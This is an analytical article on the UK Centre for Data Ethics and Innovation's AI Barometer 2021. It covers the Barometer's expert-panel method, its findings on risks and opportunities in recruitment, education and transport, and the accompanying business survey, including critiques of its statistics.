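# The UK's AI Barometer 2021

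## What the AI Barometer is and how the second edition was made

The AI Barometer is an expert assessment of the opportunities and risks of using artificial intelligence (AI) and data in the United Kingdom. It covers each sector separately, including the barriers that keep the sector from gaining the benefits or reducing the harms. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a government expert body, published the first edition in June 2020 and the second, *AI Barometer 2021* (2021), on 17 December 2021. The second edition covers recruitment and workforce management, education, and transport and logistics. The CDEI uses the term "data-driven technology", which is broader than AI and includes both machine learning and simpler systems that collect and process data, such as software that logs an employee's keystrokes.

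### The CDEI and its task

The government announced the CDEI in the Autumn Budget of 2017 and set it up the next year as an advisory committee of the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS), staffed by civil servants. It was not a regulator. According to *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2021), the CDEI's review of its first two years, the CDEI grew from 3 staff in 2018 to 46 in 2021 and had an annual budget of £4.5 million by 2021/22.

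The CDEI's terms of reference are in an annex to DCMS's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2018), the government's response to a public consultation on the new body. DCMS gave the CDEI three functions: to anticipate the risks and opportunities of data and AI, to establish and set out good practice, and to tell the government where it needed to act. Ministers held that existing law provided the foundations for governing data and AI, but that the government needed a permanent means of identifying where clearer guidelines or new rules were necessary. DCMS noted some respondents' fear that a body charged with foreseeing harms would recommend rules that stifled innovation, but kept that function in the CDEI's remit.

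In its first work programme, the CDEI (2019) therefore planned an "Analyse and Anticipate" strand alongside two large reviews, of online targeting and of algorithmic bias (systematically unfair results for some groups from an automated or computer-supported decision). The Barometer was a response to the same duty. Roger Taylor, the CDEI's first chair, opened the CDEI's *AI Barometer* (2020) by citing the instruction to scan for opportunities and risks and to find gaps in the national response. In a launch post, the CDEI (2020) said it hoped to help policymakers, regulators and other decision makers, including itself. It thought they struggled to tell which issues deserved attention first because they faced so many claims about AI with unclear evidence behind them.

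The first edition drew on more than 120 experts and covered energy and utilities, financial services, criminal justice, digital and social media, and health and social care. The CDEI chose these five sectors because they differ in how much personal data they use, how digitally mature they are, whether public or private bodies deliver the services, and who governs them. Taylor promised that later editions would cover a wider range of sectors and engage more people.

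### From literature review to published chapters

The order of the steps in 2021 is well documented, but most of the numbers are not, and the best guide to them is the methodology chapter of the 2020 edition. The method carried over at least in outline, since *Addressing barriers to responsible innovation* (2021), CDEI's launch post for the second edition, describes a "novel methodology" that CDEI had also used the year before. Where a detail below comes from 2020, its application to 2021 is an inference.

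Work on the second edition began with a review of policy and academic literature. For the first edition in 2020, a similar review and interviews had produced lists of typically 25 risks and 10 opportunities per sector. Staff then shortened each item to a sentence or two about a single event, with little on causes, to avoid steering the reader, and tested the statements with experts. The CDEI did not say how many items it listed for 2021, referring only to "a large number of technological impacts".

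When compiling its list of risks, the CDEI merged two complaints about unexplained decisions, one technical (nobody can follow the model) and one commercial (the vendor keeps it secret), because a single rule requiring explanations might address both. It left out risks that concerned only legality, such as deliberate breaches of data protection law. These choices mattered because panellists could rank only the risks on the list. Nobody could add a risk once the survey had started, though panellists could still raise one in the workshops.

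The CDEI then convened a panel for each sector. In 2021 the panels had more than 80 members in total, from industry, academia, civil society and government. The members first filled in a comparative survey. The CDEI used their answers to draw up quadrants, charts that place each opportunity or risk by the panel's ratings on two scales. Opportunities are rated on the size of the potential benefit and the difficulty of achieving it, and risks on likelihood and impact. In 2020 the CDEI defined likelihood as the chance that an event occurs and impact as the degree of harm if it does.

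All the ratings cover the following three years. The captions in the CDEI's *AI Barometer Part 3* (2021), the chapter on recruitment and workforce management, and *AI Barometer Part 5* (2021), the chapter on education, state the same period. The reason given in 2020 was that a fixed period kept the question manageable and the answers close to current problems. A 2021 rating extends to about the end of 2024, so a harm that would take a decade to appear is unlikely to rank high.

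The survey results set the agenda for the workshops that followed. In 2020 each workshop took half a day. Participants saw the results and could challenge them, then spent most of the first session on three of the risks that scored high on both scales. The second session dealt with opportunities and the third with governance. Afterwards the CDEI did further research, partly to check panellists' claims, and wrote the chapters.

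In the captions to the quadrants, the CDEI describes them as based on the panel survey but also reflecting literature, workshop discussion, "further socialising" and additional analysis. It does not separate the panel's votes from the later adjustments. Barriers have no quadrant. Panellists discussed them and CDEI staff wrote them up, so when a sector chapter calls something "the greatest barrier", that ranking rests on a different and looser procedure than "the highest-impact risk" does.

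### How pairs of statements become a ranking

The 2020 survey used pairwise comparison: panellists saw many pairs of risk statements and picked the more likely risk in each. A separate survey dealt with impact. One criminal justice pair compared the gaming of algorithmic systems (such as manipulating the data behind an offender's risk score) with the lack of clear legal responsibility for decisions that rely on algorithmic tools. The CDEI chose this format because people judge better by comparison than on an absolute scale, and because even specialists struggle to weigh more than two such risks at once. The "comparative survey" of 2021 very probably used the same method, though the phrase alone does not confirm this.

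As an invented example, suppose 15 panellists compare the likelihood of three recruitment risks in pairs: biased sifting of applications, excessive monitoring of staff, and a cyberattack on applicants' records. Ten pick biased sifting over monitoring, ten pick monitoring over the cyberattack, and 12 pick biased sifting over the cyberattack. Biased sifting ranks first, with 22 wins in its 30 comparisons, followed by monitoring with 15 and the cyberattack with 8.

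In the real surveys, each panellist judged only a fraction of the possible pairs. A list of 25 risks contains 300 pairs, and the 2020 panels made a little over 4,700 judgements across ten surveys, or about 470 per survey and 25 per panellist. The rest must be estimated with a statistical model. The standard one for such data, the Bradley–Terry model, gives every statement a strength *s*, and the chance that a panellist picks A over B is *s*(A) / (*s*(A) + *s*(B)). Strengths of 4, 2 and 1 fit the invented votes exactly. Each strength is half the one before, so the three risks are equally spaced on a logarithmic scale and score 100, 50 and 0 when that scale is set to run from 0 to 100.

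The CDEI warned that a score of zero marks the statement that panellists most consistently put last, which may still be likely or harmful. The 15 invented panellists could have cast the same votes, and produced the same scores, whether they thought all three risks were close to certain or all three were remote.

This also undermines the CDEI's 2020 lists of the top five risks in each sector, which it ranked by multiplying likelihood by impact. Multiplication makes sense for a probability and a quantity of harm, but these scores are relative. The cyberattack in the invented case gets a product of zero even if every panellist ranks it first for impact, because the other two risks seemed more likely. A quadrant avoids the problem by keeping the two scores separate.

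Many of the risks were already occurring, and the CDEI told panellists that if two seemed equally likely, they should choose the one whose impact would come sooner. A high likelihood score can therefore mean either "more probable" or "sooner", and the chart does not distinguish between them.

Opportunities went through a cruder process in 2020. Workshop participants rated them on absolute scales in a live vote, and some of the statements had been written only minutes earlier. Ratings varied widely, and many averages fell near the middle of the chart. The CDEI later thought pairwise comparison might have worked better, but it had found no suitable platform for doing this live. According to the 2021 captions, the opportunities and risks quadrants were both based on a panel survey, so the CDEI seems to have moved the opportunity ratings out of the workshop. It is unclear whether it also switched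 to pairwise comparison for them.

### The case for asking experts, and its limits

A ranking based only on data such as recorded harms, trial results or installed systems would have left most of the list blank, because little such data existed for many of these technologies. In the recruitment chapter, the CDEI reports that many vendors cite commercial confidentiality when they decline outside scrutiny, and that there is little comparable public data on how well their products work. The education panel found that the evidence that data-driven tools improve results was underdeveloped. A government that waits for measurements instead of using expert judgement will set its priorities by some less careful means, such as press coverage.

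Having panellists compare pairs of risks before the workshop improves on simply gathering experts in a room. They all answer the same question before the discussion starts, and they have to consider risks they would not have raised themselves. The workshop can then discuss any surprising results. In 2020, for example, the health and social care panel ranked the risk of inaccurate systems low, which led to a long discussion of why. The discussions also added to the earlier research, since many of the benefits to individuals and society were not prominent in the literature and only came up once the panels met.

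However, the scores are perceptions, as the CDEI acknowledged in 2020. Scarce data is the reason for asking experts, but it also limits what they can know. The survey software produced a reliability figure, from 0 to 1, for how well the answers fitted together. Over the ten surveys of 2020 it averaged 0.77 and ranged from 0.66 to 0.84, where 0.7 counts as good. That is respectable agreement for such a vague question, but the figure doesn't measure accuracy, and a panel whose members all share a mistake will also score very well.

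Panellists also had trouble with the terms. Some confused likelihood with frequency, although a failure that is certain to happen may affect only one decision in a hundred. Impact was harder still to judge, because there is no single scale for comparing a severe injury to a few people with a slight loss to millions, and each panellist had to decide privately how to weigh them. The CDEI sensibly aimed for balance when it invited panellists, but it did not sample them. A different set of 20 or 30 people might have produced a different order in the middle of the list, where the gaps are small. None of the four groups consists of job applicants, employees or pupils. Civil society organisations have to stand in for them, even though the CDEI itself says that applicants and employees bear most of the direct risk in recruitment.

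A quadrant is thus a fair guide to what informed people thought policymakers should look at first, but it doesn't measure how much harm a technology does or how many organisations use it. In 2021, the CDEI had separate evidence on use for the first time, from a survey of 965 businesses. It published the survey alongside the Barometer and summarised it in a press release the same day, *New research reveals the most pressing opportunities and barriers to trustworthy innovation*.

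### What changed between the editions

| | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Sectors | Health and social care; energy and utilities; financial services; digital and social media; criminal justice | Recruitment and workforce management; education; transport and logistics |
| Reason for the choice | Variety of contexts | Severe effects of the COVID-19 pandemic |
| Panels | More than 120 experts | More than 80 experts |
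| Rating of risks | Pairwise survey on likelihood and impact | Comparative survey on likelihood and impact (pairwise format inferred) |
| Rating of opportunities | Live vote in the workshops on benefit and difficulty | Panel survey on benefit and difficulty |
| Business survey | None | 965 businesses in eight sectors |
| Publication | One report, with a methodology chapter | Separate web chapters, with the business survey and its data |

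The second edition was smaller than the first, contrary to what Taylor had announced. It drew on 80 experts across three sectors, compared with 120 across five in the first, so the panels averaged roughly 25 experts per sector in both editions.

Despite its name, the CDEI's AI Barometer cannot track change from one edition to the next. No sector appears in both editions, so the 2021 ratings cannot be compared with earlier ones. The panels also changed with the sectors, and the research for the first edition predates the pandemic, while the CDEI chose the second edition's sectors because of it. Repeating a sector would not have been enough, because each score is relative to the other statements in the list. A risk can climb the ranking without becoming worse if the CDEI drops a more alarming one. To track change, the CDEI would have needed a fixed list of statements, many of the same panellists,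 and at least a few questions with absolute answers.

Some comparison between the two editions is still possible. In 2020 the CDEI worded common risks almost identically across sectors so that it could see which ones ranked high in very different settings. Algorithmic bias ranked high in nearly all of the five sectors covered that year and again in the three covered in 2021. Many of the experts consulted therefore shared this concern, but the rankings don't show whether the problem grew or shrank in the eighteen months between editions.

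## Opportunities and risks in the three sectors

In all three sectors, the panels judged many of the most valuable uses of data-driven technology to be among the hardest to achieve. According to the CDEI, a use was harder if it had to fit into a complex system, as long-term planning does, or if it was part of decisions people make about one another, such as how to manage staff or what a pupil needs. Uses that involve a qualitative judgement of human performance, such as scoring productivity or grading humanities work, were also harder. This is probably because such judgements have no agreed right answer to test a system against. A courier can check parcel-sorting software against the addresses on the labels, but it has no comparable record of which employees were engaged in their work.

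The 2020 panels found much the same. The CDEI (2020) counted back-office efficiency and better customer service among the easier uses, while the harder ones needed many organisations to act together or directly affected people's lives. This is probably partly because the panels were asked about opportunities for the next three years, and organisations tend to adopt valuable, easy uses early, so few of those remain to be listed.

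### Recruitment and workforce management

By 2021, vendors sold software for every stage of hiring. The CDEI lists tools that write job descriptions and target advertisements, chatbots that question applicants, programs that score CVs, and video interviews with no interviewer present. It adds that 98% of Fortune 500 companies used some data-driven system in recruitment, but those are large American companies, so the figure is a poor guide to British employers in general. In the workplace, employers used software to allocate tasks such as warehouse picking and to log keystrokes, location or presence at a desk. Vendors claimed that more ambitious products could measure productivity, engagement or wellbeing, and that some could predict the risk of employees unionising.

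The panel saw the greatest benefit in using data to audit whether decisions about applicants and staff are fair, but also rated this among the hardest opportunities to achieve. In principle, an employer that records every hiring decision can compare how often different groups pass each stage and find bias that no single decision would reveal. However, it is hard to define a correct result. To train a system to score CVs fairly, somebody must first label the experience of people from diverse backgrounds according to what they can do, and an employer's past choices are a bad source for those labels. The CDEI found limited evidence that such auditing was a mature feature of the products on sale. The panel thought auditing would be easier in hiring than in management, because hiring follows a common sequence of steps, whereas performance is hard to quantify in many jobs.

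Discrimination by hiring and management tools was one of the panel's two main worries. A system trained on an employer's past choices learns to repeat them, including any preference for men. Deleting applicants' sex from the data may not help, because the system can use other details that correlate with it. Small disadvantages also add up over the hiring process. If neurodivergent applicants are 90% as likely as others to get past each of three stages (the advertisement, the sift and the interview), they are only 73% as likely to get through all three. An employer that checks only one stage will therefore underestimate the problem. The CDEI warned that this cumulative effect was poorly understood.

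The other worry was employers' monitoring of workers. Some monitoring is plainly useful, such as a sensor that detects a worker close to a hazard, but turning the records into scores is harder to defend. Using sick leave to measure engagement, for example, penalises anyone with a chronic illness. The CDEI found no widely accepted standard for such measures. Some warehouses rewarded staff for beating picking times, then used the data to set new, usually higher targets. In a poll by the trade union Prospect, 80% of workers said they would be uncomfortable with camera monitoring and 66% with keystroke logging.

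Employers often rely on consent to collect this kind of data. Under the UK GDPR, the main data protection law, consent must be freely given, which is unlikely when one side has much more power. An employee who objects may have to find another job, and an applicant who objects may lose access to a major job platform. People can often avoid online tracking by staying anonymous, but giving an employer false personal data is impractical or illegal. The CDEI cites Amazon delivery drivers in the United States, who in March 2021 had to accept facial recognition and location tracking in their vans or lose their jobs.

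Workers bear most of the direct risk because the tools are used to judge them and they have the least influence over how the tools are designed or deployed. Employers face legal risk and may miss good candidates. The panel thought the opportunities that were most valuable and hardest to achieve would mainly benefit workers, so if only the easier uses are adopted, workers will bear the risks while employers gain the efficiency.

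Hiring software can score candidates on a weak basis. The American firm HireVue's video interview software, for example, scored them partly on facial movements, such as smiling or furrowing the brow. In 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US nonprofit, complained to the Federal Trade Commission that HireVue's tools were unproven, invasive and prone to bias. On 12 January 2021, EPIC (2021) reported that HireVue had announced it would stop using facial analysis. According to RecruitingDaily's *HCM Talent Technology Roundup Jan 22, 2021* (2021), the company had already dropped the feature in 2020. HireVue released an outside audit of its assessments with the announcement.

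HireVue said the audit had found no bias, and that it removed facial analysis because facial data correlated far less with job performance than its other measures did. Its chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga, explained in SHRM's *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening* that people's words and faces mostly give the same information. The chief executive, Kevin Parker, added that the feature was no longer worth the public concern. A bias audit checks whether a tool treats groups alike, not whether it predicts anything, so a tool that chose candidates at random would pass. HireVue continued to score candidates' language and speech patterns, which also need evidence that they predict job performance.

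Later evidence supports the panel's view on auditing. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, spoke to more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 for *Recruitment rewired*. Its summary, *Key findings*, reports that many had not fully assessed whether their automated hiring was fair, and that only a few regularly reviewed the results for bias. A longer chapter, *Fairness, bias and discrimination*, gives a more favourable account, with many employers reporting that they asked developers about bias tests, ran trials or monitored results. The two accounts are compatible if most of those checks fell short of a full assessment. One employer used a chat-based tool that sorted applicants into green, amber and red, but had no record of how often reviewers offered jobs to applicants marked red.

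The employers took part voluntarily, so the sample probably leans towards the more careful ones. The ICO looked at procedures rather than outcomes, so its findings can't show how much discrimination the tools cause. It saw no employer using emotion detection in video interviews, which suggests the British market may have moved away from it, as HireVue did. Some tools still rated the tone and content of candidates' speech to predict personality. Many employers also still relied on consent or contract as their legal basis, which the ICO considers unlikely to be appropriate in most recruitment.

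Monitoring has probably grown since 2021, but it is uncertain by how much. The UK government's consultation paper *Make Work Pay* (2026) cites a 2025 survey in which one in three organisations monitored employees' digital activity, up from one in five employers in ICO research from 2023. The comparison is faulty because the 2025 survey asked managers, more than 900 of them according to Management-Issues' *UK workplace surveillance study* (2025), while the ICO (2023) figure was the 19% of people who believed an employer had monitored them. Some workers may be monitored without knowing it. The government acknowledges that estimates of monitoring range from 20% to 85%, depending partly on the definition. It finds use particularly high in ride hailing, delivery and logistics, which fits the panel's concern about gig work.

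### Education

Educational technology, or edtech, includes tools for teachers, learners and those who run the system. In 2021, teachers could buy software that marked homework, drew up seating plans or predicted which students might fail. Learners used adaptive platforms, which estimate gaps in a pupil's knowledge from earlier answers and choose the next material accordingly. The CDEI mentions one, CENTURY, that was being trialled in UK schools. Ofsted, England's schools inspectorate, had used machine learning since 2018 to pick out schools that needed a full inspection.

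The panel placed greater social mobility and wider access to teaching among the opportunities that were most valuable and hardest to achieve. It generally preferred tools that assist teachers over tools that replace part of their work. Assistive tools might reduce paperwork, help teachers find materials, or give pupils extra support after school. But the panel thought vendors concentrated on automating teaching itself, mostly in science and mathematics, where software can easily grade answers. It feared that schools would end up with the teaching methods that were easiest to automate, whether or not they were the best.

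The panel thought personalised learning could be enormously valuable, but found that existing platforms mostly made it easier to reach more pupils, with general feedback, and did not necessarily teach better. They were most useful where a school did not offer a subject at all. Platforms meant to improve social mobility could easily miss the pupils they are intended for, because some lack the equipment to use them. The CDEI cites a 2019 study by the Office for National Statistics which found that 700,000 people aged 11 to 18 had no computer or tablet for online learning.

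According to the CDEI, most AI marking systems could identify only basic variables that might indicate a good answer and "cannot follow written arguments". They therefore suited subjects with answers that a computer can check. The panel also objected that teachers learn what their pupils understand by reading their work, and that a school that automates marking may lose that knowledge, however good the software is. The panel wanted such systems to support assessment without deciding results alone. It saw more promise in using AI to check the consistency of human examiners.

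Algorithmic bias ranked highest among the education risks for both likelihood and impact. A marking system trained on few examples of neurodivergent pupils' writing may misjudge it, and a model trained on past results may treat the effects of poverty as a lack of ability. The data also leaves out much of what shapes a pupil's results, such as life at home, and the CDEI thought it would be wrong to collect this information. The panel worried that these decisions could accumulate over a school career, and it found little sign that edtech companies or exam boards had agreed on what fairness meant.

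Learning platforms also raised concerns about pupils' data, because they collect far more detailed records than earlier edtech did and outside companies hold them. Researchers who want to use the National Pupil Database, a government dataset, must apply for each query and explain its public benefit. Vendors typically get access to data much more easily, and for school pupils they usually rely on consent that parents give under a school's general terms. Panellists doubted that families knew what they had agreed to, or how long a company would keep the records. The CDEI noted that such data is very easy to trace back to a person. Panellists were less worried about software that watches pupils' faces for signs of attention, because few UK schools used it.

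The statement about written arguments is now out of date. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, well within the panel's three-year period, and by 2026 AI could write coursework well enough to worry Ofqual, England's exam regulator. *More 'scrutiny' of coursework plans to protect exams from AI* (Dyson, 2026) reported that plans for written coursework in reformed qualifications would face "far more scrutiny". In November, Tes' *Ofqual* (2026) reported a warning from the regulator's head, Ian Bauckham, that students who hid their use of AI in coursework could lose a whole GCSE or A-level. A system that can write an essay of that standard can also follow the argument in one. But the ban on hidden AI help doesn't show whether AI can mark as fairly and consistently as a good examiner. The panel's case for keeping teachers involved in marking therefore still holds, though no longer because AI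 can't follow a written argument.

The episode also shows that a fixed list of risks can miss important ones. The CDEI's discussion of education covered what schools, vendors and exam boards might do with AI, but not pupils handing in AI-written work, which became a serious problem for the regulator.

### Transport and logistics

The CDEI identified three main opportunities in transport and logistics: greater energy efficiency, lower emissions and smoother trade flows at borders. *UK stocktake AI developments*, a summary of the Barometer by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, gives the panel's reasoning. AI applications in this sector were already among the broadest and most advanced in the economy, but mainly within individual supply chains, such as those of big supermarkets. The larger gains, above all for the climate, required systems that covered road, rail, air and shipping together.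 One growing example was "Mobility as a Service", in which a provider links different forms of transport so that customers can plan a whole journey or delivery at once.

Companies have weak reasons to build such systems. A haulier that buys route-planning software saves fuel, but the benefit of cleaner air goes to everybody else. Sharing lorry space with a competitor might save more, but the haulier would have to reveal where its customers are. The panel said more generally that many of the sector's benefits are spread across other parties, so the interests of developers, users and environmental bodies may not match.

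Connected systems also bring risks of their own. Gilbert + Tobin list them without a ranking:

- Each link between transport systems gives attackers another way in. The recruitment panel rated cyberattacks lower than some other sectors did, partly because hiring is rarely urgent or dangerous. Rail and road control can be both.
- A person may have to take over when an automated system fails, and may be too slow to do so in time.
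- A company that collects most of the data in a market can gain an advantage no rival can match. In rail, some contracts had let contractors benefit from analysing public bodies' data, for example to improve scheduling, while the public bodies missed out.

The judgement that system-wide uses would be hard to achieve held up over the three years. In December 2024, O'Rourke wrote in *AI readiness in the transport sector* that UK transport, logistics and warehousing had "struggled to adopt AI", and blamed silos and a lack of common standards. In *Bridging the gap*, a report for the research company TRL, Martin, Jamal and colleagues (2025) identified eight barriers from a literature review and two industry workshops. They describe a "fragmented data landscape" in a passage quoted in TransportXtra's *Move to AI in transport being hindered by key barriers, says TRL* (2025). This is agreement between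 two groups of experts using similar methods, so it is weaker support than a measurement would be. The evidence is also compatible with the CDEI's description of an advanced sector, if a few large firms are well ahead of the rest.

Most of the available figures on emissions are projections. The World Economic Forum's *Intelligent Transport, Greener Future* estimates that AI could cut freight emissions by up to 15%. Freight produces about 8% of global emissions, so this would cut the global total by at most about 1.2%. Part of that saving would come from moving goods to cleaner forms of transport. Software can recommend the switch, but it also requires trains, ships and terminals. The World Economic Forum (2026) believes that AI can already reduce emissions, but warns that poor governance could weaken the benefit. Neither source measures how much British operators have cut their emissions.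 The claim about borders is even harder to assess, because the CDEI's announcements name no particular system and set no target.

### Risks common to all three sectors

The CDEI names four top risks that all three sectors share: biased algorithmic decisions, low accuracy, the failure of consent to give people real control over their data, and a lack of transparency about how organisations use AI and data. Only bias and failed consent were also among the five common risks it named in 2020. The 2020 edition also has a table of 19 risks common to its sectors, which seems to run roughly from higher to lower risk, although cyberattacks come fourth in the table and are missing from the list of five.

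| Risk | Row in the 2020 table of 19 | Named as a top common risk in 2020 | Named as a top common risk in 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic bias | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Lack of explainability | 2 | Yes | No |
| Limited resources of regulators | 3 | Yes | No |
| Higher-impact cyberattacks | 4 | No | No |
| Failure of consent | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of trust in institutions | 6 | Yes | No |
| Lack of transparency | 7 | No | Yes |
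| Low accuracy | 17 | No | Yes |

The risk of low accuracy moved furthest, from near the bottom of the table to the top four, most likely because the sectors changed. Recruitment and education both use software to estimate qualities that have no agreed measure, such as engagement or potential, so a tool can be wrong for years before anyone notices. Two of the risks that dropped out, regulators' limited resources and low trust, reappear in the 2021 chapters as barriers, so the CDEI may simply have moved them to another heading.

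Failed consent is the more revealing of the two risks that persisted. Experts expect bias to rank high in any such exercise, but the CDEI was surprised in 2020 that the panels rated failed consent a high or medium risk in every sector. The 2021 panels reached a similar view about job applicants and schoolchildren, two very different groups who cannot easily refuse.

Poor transparency makes the other three risks worse, because people cannot meaningfully agree to something nobody has explained to them. Buyers also cannot spot a biased or inaccurate tool if the vendor withholds its test results. Most of the privacy information the ICO reviewed for its 2026 report was too vague to tell candidates how employers were processing their data. In the ICO's 2024 audit of companies that make hiring tools, at least one provider described its accuracy as only "at least better than random", according to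 Simmons & Simmons' *AI in recruitment*.

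## Barriers to adoption according to experts and businesses

In its launch post for the 2021 edition, the CDEI named several barriers shared by the three sectors: low trust, unclear governance, markets that buyers find hard to navigate, risks that are hard to deal with (including measures of unproven validity), and users' poor understanding of data. Firms in the business survey ranked the barriers differently, with money near the top and trust near the bottom.

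### The experts' barriers

The CDEI called unclear governance the greatest barrier in recruitment and workforce management, because no single law covers the software employers use to judge people. If an employer uses a system to score its staff, data protection law limits what the system may collect, and the Human Rights Act 1998 protects privacy, which matters particularly when people work from home. The Equality Act 2010 applies if the scores disadvantage disabled staff, for example. If the employer dismisses somebody with more than two years' service over a low score, the Employment Rights Act 1996 requires it to act fairly. How these laws apply to a given tool depends largely on past court decisions, and one developer of recruitment software told the CDEI that, without clear governance, developers had to be "detectives in case law".

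Legal advice on data-driven tools costs small firms proportionally more. If advice on a tool cost a hypothetical £10,000, an employer with 20 staff would pay £500 per employee and an employer with 2,000 would pay £5. Some employers may avoid the tools for fear of breaking the law. Many regulators had few resources for data-driven technology, and recruitment seemed to be a low priority for them. Employment bodies such as Acas, the workplace conciliation service, had published guidance, but it usually did not explain how to interpret the regulations.

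Education is the clearest example of a market where buyers cannot judge the products. English schools largely manage themselves, so they buy edtech separately and in small quantities, with no standard procedure. Some teachers review products online, and the Education Endowment Foundation, a research charity, evaluates types of intervention. According to the CDEI, neither source was detailed enough to help a school choose between specific products, and there was no formal assurance scheme. Schools therefore tried products, discarded those that didn't meet their needs, and bought others. It is also expensive for vendors to show that a product improves results, and they gain little from good evidence if schools can't tell it from a rival's advertising.

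Measures of unproven validity, such as scores for productivity or engagement, make it even harder to compare products. Users may also read too much into a score. The CDEI said that medical staff are used to diagnostic tools that are sometimes wrong, but doubted that recruiters typically had the same skill.

Poor data limits what even a sound product can do. Because employers' records differ, a hiring system that tests well at one employer may be inaccurate at another. In education, the panel found that schools, exam boards, regulators and industry lacked good ways to share data.

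Low trust partly results from all these problems. Teachers doubted that some tools had any educational value, and public concern had led exam bodies to pause some edtech development. In employment, the CDEI cited a survey by the Chartered Institute of Personnel and Development, the professional body for human resources, in which 73% of employees thought monitoring technology would damage trust between workers and employers. But distrust slows adoption only if the people who feel it can refuse the technology. The CDEI also reported that worldwide demand for employee surveillance software rose by 87% in April 2020, so employers were buying it whatever their staff thought. Organised workers have more influence. In December 2020, for example, Royal Mail and the Communication Workers Union ended a two-year dispute with an agreement that included principles for introducing new technology.

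The 2020 edition sorted barriers into six types: data, knowledge, workforce, market, governance and trust. The CDEI described public distrust as the most fundamental, and thought that poor data, uncoordinated policy and a lack of transparency contributed to it. Most of this carried over to 2021. The main change was in the market barriers, which in 2020 were gaps in funding and firms' fear of losing profits. In 2021 the CDEI instead stressed buyers' lack of information. The 2021 launch post does not list a shortage of money among the common barriers, although it was among the most frequent answers in the CDEI's own business survey.

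### The Business Innovation Survey

The polling company Ipsos MORI interviewed 965 businesses for the survey between March and May 2021, 699 by telephone and 266 online. The Enterprise Research Centre analysed the answers in a report for the CDEI (2021). Of the businesses, 101 were vendors, whose main activities included supplying AI or other data-driven technology; 176 were users, which used or were piloting it; and 688 were non-users. Of the non-users, 110 planned to introduce the technology and 533 did not.

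The survey covered eight sectors: manufacturing, retail, healthcare, education, finance, transport and logistics, energy and utilities, and the digital and communications industry. It did not cover recruitment, although 24% of users applied the technology in human resources. In each of education and transport, only 13% of firms were users, or about 17 and 12 businesses respectively. Those numbers are far too small to test what the sector panels said, so the survey can only be compared with the experts' general conclusions.

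The analysts used official statistics to weight the answers by size of business within each sector. Firms with 50 or more employees were 67 of the 176 users interviewed but made up about a fifth of the weighted results, because most firms are smaller. The published size bands start at ten employees, so the smallest businesses are missing. The CDEI warned that the survey did not represent all UK firms, and that the pandemic may have affected the answers, particularly those about money.

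The table shows the percentage of each group that named each barrier. Firms could name several.

| Barrier | Vendors (101) | Users (176) | Non-users with plans (110) | Non-users without plans (533) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of funds | 48 | 44 | 40 | 18 |
| Limited technology capabilities | 28 | 43 | 32 | 23 |
| Competing investment priorities | 50 | 37 | 3 | 1 |
| Customers' low digital maturity | 55 | 34 | 32 | 27 |
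| Lack of skills or difficulty attracting talent | 42 | 29 | 28 | 15 |
| Unclear business case (vendors and users) or limited benefits (non-users) | 30 | 27 | 32 | 62 |
| Difficulty getting good data | 28 | 23 | 24 | 11 |
| Uncertainty about regulation or legal responsibility | 18 | 19 | 21 | 16 |
| Lack of in-house skills for ethical governance | 16 | 19 | 28 | 23 |
| Concern about bias | 14 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
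| Concern about publicity and public attitudes | 19 | 8 | 1 | 7 |

Lack of funds was the most common barrier for users, especially small ones. It was named by 49% of users with fewer than 50 employees, compared with 30% of larger users. Vendors most often cited their customers' low digital maturity. Most non-users with no plans to adopt the technology saw little benefit in it. Relatively few of them mentioned funds, probably because they had no reason to work out whether they could afford it. Cheaper software would therefore do more to help firms that already want it than to persuade others to adopt it.

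Half of vendors and 37% of users named competing priorities as a barrier, but almost no non-users did, which seems odd because non-users have budgets too. Perhaps interviewers did not offer non-users that option and recorded it only when a firm brought it up. Comparisons across the columns are safer for barriers such as funds or skills, which all four groups named often.

### The publicised figures and their bases

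Of the 176 users surveyed, 70% (about 123 firms, or 13% of the full sample of 965) said additional legal guidance would be useful, as did 62% of the 101 vendors. The published results contain no such question for the non-users, who made up 71% of the sample. The CDEI put the finding more strongly in its press release, writing that 70% of "businesses" wanted more information to help them with the legal requirements for collecting, using and sharing data. Computer Weekly repeated the figure as a result from the whole survey.

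For a simple random sample, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the share and *n* the number of firms. With *p* = 0.7 and *n* = 176, this gives 6.8 percentage points, so the true figure for users probably lies between 63% and 77%. Weighting makes the estimate less precise because some firms count for more than others. If the weights depended only on whether a firm had 50 employees, the 176 users would give about as much precision as 155 equally weighted ones, and the margin would rise to 7.2 points. The real weights also varied by sector, so this margin is approximate too. By any of these calculations, a clear majority of users wanted guidance, but it was a mistake to attribute their view to businesses in general.

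The press release's claim about healthcare is much weaker. The CDEI reported that healthcare had the highest proportion of businesses using AI extensively, at 10%, compared with 8% in retail and an average of 5% across all sectors. The healthcare figure represents about 11 of the 114 healthcare businesses interviewed, and its margin of error before weighting is about 5.5 points, a range of roughly 5% to 15%. The analysts marked statistically significant differences between sectors with asterisks, and none of the figures for extensive use has one, so healthcare's first place could easily be due to chance. The sample also left out the NHS, other public bodies and social care, so the figure does not cover most British healthcare.

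The CDEI also reported on the Barometer's main web page that 78% of businesses that used the technology extensively in their processes wanted further legal guidance, and that 87% wanted free or subsidised legal support. Only 51 firms were in this group, so the margins of error are about 11 and 9 points. Gilbert + Tobin found it striking that demand for guidance "rose to 78%" among extensive users, but 70% of partial users wanted it too, and the analysts did not mark the difference as significant. They did mark the difference as significant for legal support, which 66% of partial users wanted.

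In its launch post, the CDEI wrongly named "low digital and data maturity (43%)" as the most prominent barrier for users. In the survey, 43% is the figure for limited technology capabilities, and lack of funds was slightly higher at 44%. The CDEI also wrote that vendors' greatest barrier was a shortage of resources, above all skilled staff. That came from a separate question about concerns when building and delivering products, in which 17% mentioned skilled staff. When asked about barriers, vendors most often cited customers' digital maturity.

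### Why the experts and the firms differ

The experts stressed trust and governance, but only 8% of users named bias as a barrier, 8% public attitudes and 19% legal uncertainty. When users chose the most constraining barrier, 24% picked lack of funds and just 2% picked legal uncertainty. Yet 70% of users said more legal guidance would be useful, so at least 51% said this without naming legal uncertainty as a barrier.

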